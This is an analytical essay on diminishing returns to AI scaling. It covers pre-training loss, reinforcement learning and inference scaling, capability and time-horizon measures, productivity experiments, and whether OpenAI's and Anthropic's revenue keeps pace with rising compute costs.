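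Even if GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, that increase was smaller than the earlier ones. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase is just over half the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and a threefold increase is about a quarter of it. The scaling laws therefore predict a correspondingly smaller improvement.

Many people expected more from GPT-4.5. Fortune (2025) quotes a critic who called it "a nothing burger", and two former OpenAI employees who said the company had meant it to be GPT-5 but never saw the across-the-board jump it wanted. OpenAI emphasised that the model made fewer false statements and had better emotional intelligence. Interconnects describes both improvements as valuable but hard to notice in casual use. The model was expensive, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens.

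GPT-4.5 also faced stronger competition than GPT-4 had. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the news site Transformer quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. So the disappointment partly reflects how much developers had improved smaller models in the two years since GPT-4.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI adds that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

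In those years, models improved a great deal while training compute hardly grew. That doesn't mean more pre-training would have been wasted, since OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models and had a limited supply of chips. But size alone evidently wasn't enough. Transformer notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model at the time, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

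### Pre-training in 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the pre-training losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026). These losses are rare evidence of what pre-training has achieved. OpenAI measured them on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the exception, with about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Its pre-training had therefore worked, even though the model was poorly received. Users preferred models that predicted text less well but had better post-training.

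The loss then began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, which tests AI models, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the second rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, compared with 0.07 over the previous three and a quarter years. METR later put the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

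Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that the figures may not be adjusted for a change of tokenizer at GPT-4o. That change could distort comparisons between older and newer models, but it wouldn't by itself explain a sharp fall that began in 2026.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes the data as confirmation of his title, but would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, we can't tell whether the loss fell because OpenAI used much more compute or because it used compute better, so we can't calculate how much each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss.

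Anthropic's figures suggest that its methods mattered a great deal. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now the company's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI in December. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new records. That is less than five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, and these models can do far more.

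### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers use it to produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. These gains don't show up in pre-training loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as a drawback of using loss to set limits on AI development.

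Kaplan compared loss with AECI, an index that Anthropic calculates from a range of capability tests. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reproduces these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss about 3 percent lower. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

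The 10-point gain doesn't give a very useful estimate of the return on compute, because it's unclear how much more compute GPT-4.5 used than GPT-4o. It used 1.7 times as much on Epoch AI's estimates, or about five times as much if it used ten times GPT-4's compute. If the whole gain came from compute, the return could be anywhere from 14 to 44 points per tenfold increase. Radar Digital also cautions that the AECI scores come from tests run with different settings.

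Training can improve a reasoning model by making each token of its reasoning more useful, and by teaching it to use many more tokens well. The second improvement makes the model more expensive every time someone uses it. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the two effects using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, and the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet often called 3.6. He assumed that 3.6 was the base model for 3.7.

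For each benchmark, Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and read off the score it implied at the base model's answer length. The difference between that score and the base model's actual score is the gain from training when answer length stays the same. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
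|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens, so the gain was about 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in inference compute.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same pair of models and attributed about half the gain to each source. They compared the base model with the reasoning model with its thinking switched off. Ord points out that the reasoning model still wrote answers about twice as long, so part of the gain they attributed to training came from length. His correction is reasonable, and the nearly equal losses that Kaplan later published for these two Claude models support his assumption about the base.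 But his percentages describe only one pair of models on three benchmarks. Ord acknowledges that it would be more important to know what happens between generations of reasoning models.

In a later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord concludes more generally that reinforcement learning scales poorly and that most of its benefit comes from longer reasoning. Epoch AI is more favourable. It estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, and that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Post-training had previously used only about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, so tripling it added little compute. The two views are compatible, because Epoch AI's saving applies to training, while Ord is concerned with the compute needed to run the model afterwards.

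Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to a broader version of Ord's claim. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, it argues that we should compare the cost of running a model with the cost of paying a person to do the same task. If a model spends $1 on a one-hour task and $10 on a ten-hour task, the higher cost reflects the size of the task. On this definition, inference scaling means getting better results from a model by spending more relative to the human cost. *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* states the organisation's overall conclusion in its title.

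Ord's benchmark results would still count as inference scaling under this definition, since the questions stayed the same while the answers grew up to 30 times longer. The objection is stronger when his percentages are applied to agents that take on longer and longer jobs. If a later model does better at the same fraction of human cost, it has improved through something other than inference scaling. Ord expects developers to return to pre-training to some extent. In Tremlett and Ord's discussion thread, he said he expects a mixture of all three kinds of scaling once companies have used up the cheap gains from reinforcement learning.

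### Capability indexes and task length

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can follow models over a longer period than any single test allows. METR publishes a similar index. Both organisations mainly track progress over time, as compute increases, data improves, reinforcement learning is added and answers get longer all at once.

Epoch AI tested four measures of AI progress for an acceleration and found that three sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML, followed a single straight line. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If so, the acceleration on the other three measures was partly specific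 to the skills developers trained.

In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall much faster, but neither index showed a matching change. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, describes a METR research note's hypothesis that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Improvement in that skill could raise benchmark scores even when the loss doesn't fall, and a slowdown in that improvement could hide the benefit of a falling loss. Part of the gain may also have gone unmeasured, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

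METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to the podcast AXRP in *47* (2026). METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, they doubled about every three and a half months among more recent models, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

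The older trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, can be roughly converted to compute. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, it grew about 4.3-fold per doubling, so a tenfold increase went with a horizon about three times as long. If we credit the whole trend to training compute alone, growing fourfold a year, a tenfold increase went with a horizon about seven times as long. That is an upper limit on compute's effect, because better methods also contributed. The faster trend is harder to convert because it comes from a period when most leading models used little more training compute than GPT-4.

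Horizons measured on benchmarks also overstate what models do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from capability scores with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 percent, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that this ratio is rising, which means that horizons in ordinary work are growing more slowly than the inferred ones. The practical return to compute may therefore be lower than the conversion suggests.

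### Professionals using models of different sizes

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the economist Ali Merali measured the benefit of extra training compute most directly. In his experiment, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or with none. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised their speed by 12.3 percent, their earnings per minute by 16.1 percent and their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

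In a second paper under the same main title (2025), Merali extended the experiment to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They revised reports, analysed test results, made slides and evaluated contracts, in tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Merali again assigned each person either one of 13 models or no model. Experienced professionals graded the work, and a good grade doubled the participant's pay for the task.

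Access to any model raised base earnings per minute by 81 percent, but the differences between models were much smaller. Tenfold more training compute was associated with about 6 percent less time per task, though this estimate is weak (p ≈ 0.31). The data are compatible with anything from 16 percent less time to 6 percent more, by a rough calculation from that p-value.

Merali found a clearer trend by release date, with each year of progress reducing the time by about 8 percent. To split this between compute and better methods, Merali multiplied the effect of compute by its annual growth of about sixfold and attributed the remainder to methods. The paper's abstract attributes 56 percent of the gain to compute and 44 percent to methods, while its discussion gives 58 and 42, which matches the arithmetic. Any error in the compute estimate carries over into this split. The split may also overstate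 compute's share, because larger models tended to be newer and so used better methods.

In Merali's study, the strongest models did better without people's help. On tasks that needed no outside tools, models working alone gained 0.51 points on the seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best averaged more than 6. People working alone averaged 3.52, and people working with a model averaged about 4.35, however good the model was. They improved the drafts of weak models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7, but made the drafts of the strongest models worse.

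If these trends held, the 70-fold increase in compute in Ord's comparison would raise the grade of a model's unaided answers by about 0.9 points, make a translator about 24 percent faster, and save a consultant, analyst or manager about 11 percent of their time. A reader would notice the change in the unaided answers, but an employer who looked only at the finished work of people using a model would have seen no improvement in quality.

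The experiments probably understate what current models can add. Participants used a plain chat window with limited tools, and the benefits were small when a task required several steps in other software. Someone who delegates a whole task to an agent would get a grade closer to the model's own than to the average of 4.35. The tasks were also short, so the experiments couldn't measure the value of completing a job that a weaker model would fail altogether.

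### How the scale changes the picture

| Measure | Change with ten times the compute | Shape of the returns |
|---|---|---|
| Grade of a model working alone | 0.51 points higher | logarithmic |
| Grade of a professional using a model | no detectable change | flat |
| Time a professional needs | about 6% less, very uncertain | very shallow power law |
| Translator's speed | 12.3% higher | shallow power law |
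| Length of task completed | about 3 times as long (effective compute) | steeper power law |

At this rate, doubling a translator's speed would take about a million times more compute, about as much as halving the total loss under Kaplan and colleagues' law. Halving the time that the consultants, analysts and managers needed would take about 250 billion times more compute. These extrapolations aren't forecasts, but they show that a useful measure can respond to compute as slowly as the loss does, or more slowly. Task length responds far faster, doubling with about every 4.3-fold increase in effective compute.

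Part of this difference comes from the units. Suppose a model can complete one-hour tasks, and each tenfold increase in compute triples that length. The next three models complete tasks of 3, 9 and 27 hours. On a chart with a logarithmic scale for length, the three steps are equal, and the returns look logarithmic. In hours, the steps are 2, 6 and 18, so each tenfold increase adds more than the last. In hours per unit of compute, the returns fall by 70 percent at every step.

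Percentages of correct answers also distort the apparent returns to compute, because they can't go above 100. Forethought's essay on inference scaling shows that when scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, that line is the middle of an S-shaped curve, which becomes visible when the chart covers a wider range. Returns on a single benchmark can therefore look steep, steady or exhausted, depending on how hard its questions are for the models tested. An index that combines many benchmarks avoids the ceiling, but its designers have to decide how much ability a point represents.

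Measuring a model's gains in hours of human work makes them easier to interpret, but doesn't show what they are worth. A participant in Tremlett and Ord's thread noted that, at a constant wage, a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, so the gain can't pay for more than a doubling of compute. The participant thought this too simple. A model that can finish a whole project may be worth much more than one that can do half of it, if someone would otherwise have to learn the entire project to finish it.

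## Can the rising cost be met, and is it worth paying?

Developers have met the cost so far because budgets grew while chips and training methods improved. At recent rates, halving the excess loss takes about a year and a half and six to eight times the money. That pace will be hard to keep up beyond about 2028, when supplies of text, chips and money all come under strain. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has so far at least kept up with their spending on compute, but the published figures don't show how much of that revenue came from training larger models.

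### How fast the inputs grow

Toby Ord's estimate that effective compute grows 12-fold a year combines fourfold growth in training compute with a threefold gain from better methods. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, multiplying it by k takes

t = ln k / ln g

years. At Ord's rate, the 49-fold to 90-fold increase that halves the excess loss takes 1.6 to 1.8 years. The millionfold increase that halves the total loss under Kaplan and colleagues' law takes 5.6 years.

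The current estimate for compute growth is higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6.

The gain from better methods is much less certain. The threefold figure goes back to a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 230 models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later and sceptical review of such estimates by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Ho finds that number hard to believe, because it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design.

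Direct experiments give lower figures. Patel and Han combined the newest public recipe with the newest public data and found a gain of 1.57 times a year since 2019, or about 15-fold in all. Multiplying the separate effects of recipes and data would imply a 44-fold gain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls. Latecomers can train on the outputs of stronger models, so this rate probably overstates the gain for developers of the most capable models.

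| Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to halve the excess loss | Time for a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 times | 2.4 to 2.8 years | 8.6 years |
| 1.57 times | 7.9 times | 1.9 to 2.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 3 times | 15 times | 1.4 to 1.7 years | 5.1 years |
| 10 times | 50 times | 1.0 to 1.2 years | 3.5 years |

The last row is too optimistic as an estimate for pre-training loss, because post-training improves a model's answers without lowering that loss. The third row is the closest update of Ord's calculation.

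Epoch AI also estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than compute, because a dollar spent on chips buys about 49 percent more performance each year. Over the 1.4 to 1.7 years in the third row, the cost of a training run rises six- to eightfold, which is still a large increase but much less than 49- to 90-fold.

No single company has to follow this trend. OpenAI's pre-training loss barely changed for almost three years after GPT-4, when most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times Ord's figure for GPT-4. The table therefore describes what developers could have achieved with the largest budgets, but most chose to use their compute for other things.

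### Do better methods change the exponent?

Ord argues in Forethought's essay that better methods don't improve how error scales with compute. After a year of progress, halving the error still multiplies the compute required by the same factor, though reaching any given error takes a third as much compute. If he is right, a new method saves the same share of compute at every scale, whereas one that raised the scaling exponent would save a larger share as scale increases.

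In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training models of up to 29 million parameters. They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network language models commonly used before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. At that rate, the transformer's advantage grows about 19-fold with each halving of the excess loss. The transformer's exponent was 0.093, so each halving took about 1,700 times as much compute. The same figures imply about 32,000 times as much for the LSTM.

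They then undid four improvements made to the transformer since 2017, including changes to how it encodes each token's position. The older version needed more compute, but its exponent was almost the same. Switching between two common training algorithms didn't change the exponent either.

Ord's claim therefore holds for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but not for the switch to the transformer. Ho and colleagues had attributed only about a fifth of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, to that switch, though they warned that this might be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the gain to it at 2023 levels of compute, and another 16 percent to Chinchilla's better split between model size and data, which also saves more at larger scales. But their LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023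 figure is an extrapolation of about five orders of magnitude. The evidence on filtering leaves open the possibility that better data also raises the exponent.

If most of the gain from better methods depends on scale, the yearly gain would shrink if budgets stopped growing, because part of it comes from using the transformer at ever larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. As compute grows, the model's measured efficiency rises by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

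Ord's comparison with computer science is also a little harsh. A lower constant matters little in computer science because problems can grow without limit while the improvement happens once. But a threefold gain that recurred every year would offset a 49-fold increase in about three and a half years, with the exponent unchanged.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, builds an argument on this kind of repetition. Lu separates the computation that a scaling law requires from the energy and time needed to carry it out. Suppose a developer has the same power supply every year, and efficiency doubles β times a year. After t years, the share of the original excess loss that remains is

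X(t) = [1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2)]^(−κ)

where κ is the compute exponent. With the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.178 and no gains in efficiency, the first halving takes 48 years and the second takes about 2,350 more. If efficiency doubles every two years, as in Moore's law for computer chips, they take about 8 and 11 years. With two doublings a year, each takes about 3 years.

*The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, applied the formula to the total loss and set a target of 0.68 nats per token. No gain in efficiency would reach that target, because it is far below the fitted floor of about 1.8. The 2026 version avoids the problem by applying the formula only to the loss above that floor.

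Lu's conclusion that the doublings are required assumes a fixed power supply, but developers haven't kept theirs fixed. If better methods bring a threefold gain each year, they account for about 41 percent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, rising budgets for about 45 percent, and cheaper chips for the rest. Lu's argument will matter more once budgets stop growing.

### Text, chips and money up to 2030

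Under the refitted law, each halving of the excess takes 6.7 times as much text if training stays compute-optimal. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Epoch AI's work, the stock of high-quality text is about 300 trillion tokens, and developers are expected to use it up between 2026 and 2032. Compute-optimal training would use the whole stock at about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 80 times what Grok 4 used. The predicted excess at that point is 0.022 nats, about half of it from the limited data. A developer that then kept growing the model on the same text could halve the excess at most once more, however much compute it used.

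This puts the limit far beyond the range of the data behind the law, and developers will probably run short of text sooner. Patel and Han note that developers over-train leading models on up to 100 times more text than is compute-optimal for their size. According to the lecture slides *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), mixture-of-experts models also need text in proportion to all their parameters, including those not used for a given token, and training on the same text more than about twice harms them more than it harms ordinary models.

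Text written by models could extend the supply of training data. Patel and Han didn't test this, and they think pre-training progress would stall if such text helped little. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examined whether a shortage of data could stop AI progress from accelerating and concluded that it would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

Training time is another constraint. The largest training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile and that the largest will reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gives a similar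 guess of 3.5, partly for other reasons. Halving the excess would then take 1.7 to 1.9 years, a modest delay.

Chips and power would allow roughly one more halving beyond Grok 4 in a single data centre. *Trends in AI* expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so nine months at 40 percent of full speed would give about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 70 times Grok 4's total. That would require the whole site, which Meta is unlikely to devote to one model. Power affects how soon such sites can open, since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

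*Trends in AI* also says that current trends appear set to continue through 2030. If training compute grew fivefold a year for five years after Grok 4, which came out in mid-2025, it would reach about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Supplying that much would take about 45 data centers the size of Hyperion running for nine months.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains why growth at this rate can't last without an economic transformation. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI can grow faster than the total because it and Anthropic together used only about 15 to 20 percent of it at the end of 2025. If their combined share started at 20 percent and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 40 percent within two and a half years and 80 percent within five. After that, they could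 grow only as fast as the world makes chips.

Yearly investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, almost 1 percent of the world economy. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would require this investment to more than double every year. Even if it only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. If it doesn't, progress would continue more slowly, because chips would keep improving and companies could train new models with the computing power they already had.

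Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in June 2026 that investment by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow or raise capital to cover the difference, and an August study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

### Why anyone paid

Ord attributes the early enthusiasm to both the size of the possible benefits and companies' ability to pay for experiments thousands of times larger than any before. AI might eventually replace more than half of all human labour, and a well-funded project could achieve benefits on that scale before the cost became too high, even if each step was inefficient.

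This explains why a poor rate of return in nats could still be a good investment, but not how long it would stay one. Ord proposed a test for that in the interview with 80,000 Hours. If ten times as much training brings only five times the revenue, and the next tenfold increase does the same, investors may stop paying. Revenue per dollar of training would halve with each increase. After three increases, a company whose revenue began at eight times its training cost would do no better than break even on training.

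Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*, that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, but that the value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

The two views fit into one formula. Let intelligence be I = ln C, where C is the resources used, and suppose value grows exponentially with intelligence:

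V ∝ e^(kI) = C^k

Ord's example of five times the revenue for ten times the resources corresponds to k = 0.70. At k = 1, value grows in proportion to cost, and above 1 each additional dollar brings in more than the last. If value grows faster than exponentially with I, then k rises with I, and value eventually grows faster than cost whatever the initial k. The logarithmic relation between resources and intelligence already implies the diminishing returns Ord describes, so the disagreement is entirely about k. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so only the relation between resources and value can be checked.

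### Revenue against cost

Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has so far done better than Ord warned. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's revenue grew 3.4-fold per year after passing $1 billion, and Anthropic's grew tenfold per year. *The finances of AI* estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute grew threefold per year and Anthropic's fourfold.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

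| | Growth in revenue | Growth in compute spending | Revenue growth per tenfold rise in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's warning | 5 times | 10 times | 5 times |
| OpenAI, latest year | 3.1 times | 3.1 times | about 10 times |
| OpenAI, longer trend | 3.4 times a year | 3 times a year | about 13 times |
| Anthropic, longer trend | 10 times a year | 4 times a year | about 46 times |

The last column extends each company's growth rates to a tenfold rise in spending, so small errors in the rates can change its figures a lot. OpenAI's revenue is growing about as fast as its spending. The company expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and break even in 2030, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*.

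Anthropic is far above the line, and its losses have shrunk accordingly. Epoch AI cites a company projection of a $5.2 billion loss on $4.5 billion of revenue for 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, the operating loss was $567 million, about 3 percent of revenue. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, describes slower growth alongside higher costs.

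These figures can't settle Ord's test, which is about training, because spending on compute also covers running the models for customers. That part rises almost automatically with sales, so a company's revenue and compute spending could grow together even if larger training runs brought in no extra revenue.

They also do not isolate the effect of scale. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than five times GPT-4's estimated training compute, so a large part of Anthropic's growth must have come from better methods, reinforcement learning and products such as coding agents. That growth is therefore weak evidence that customers will pay for another tenfold increase in pre-training.

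Some of the growth also came from taking business from a rival. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of American companies' spending on AI rose to 40 percent while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent. Altman's claim is about value to society, which could be higher than revenue if users would have paid more, or lower if AI mainly moves income from one firm to another.

The largest gap is in timing, because this year's revenue comes from models already trained, while much of the spending is for models and data centres still to come. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute, according to Rijo, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash on hand at $131 billion. Anthropic can pay the rest only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying money.
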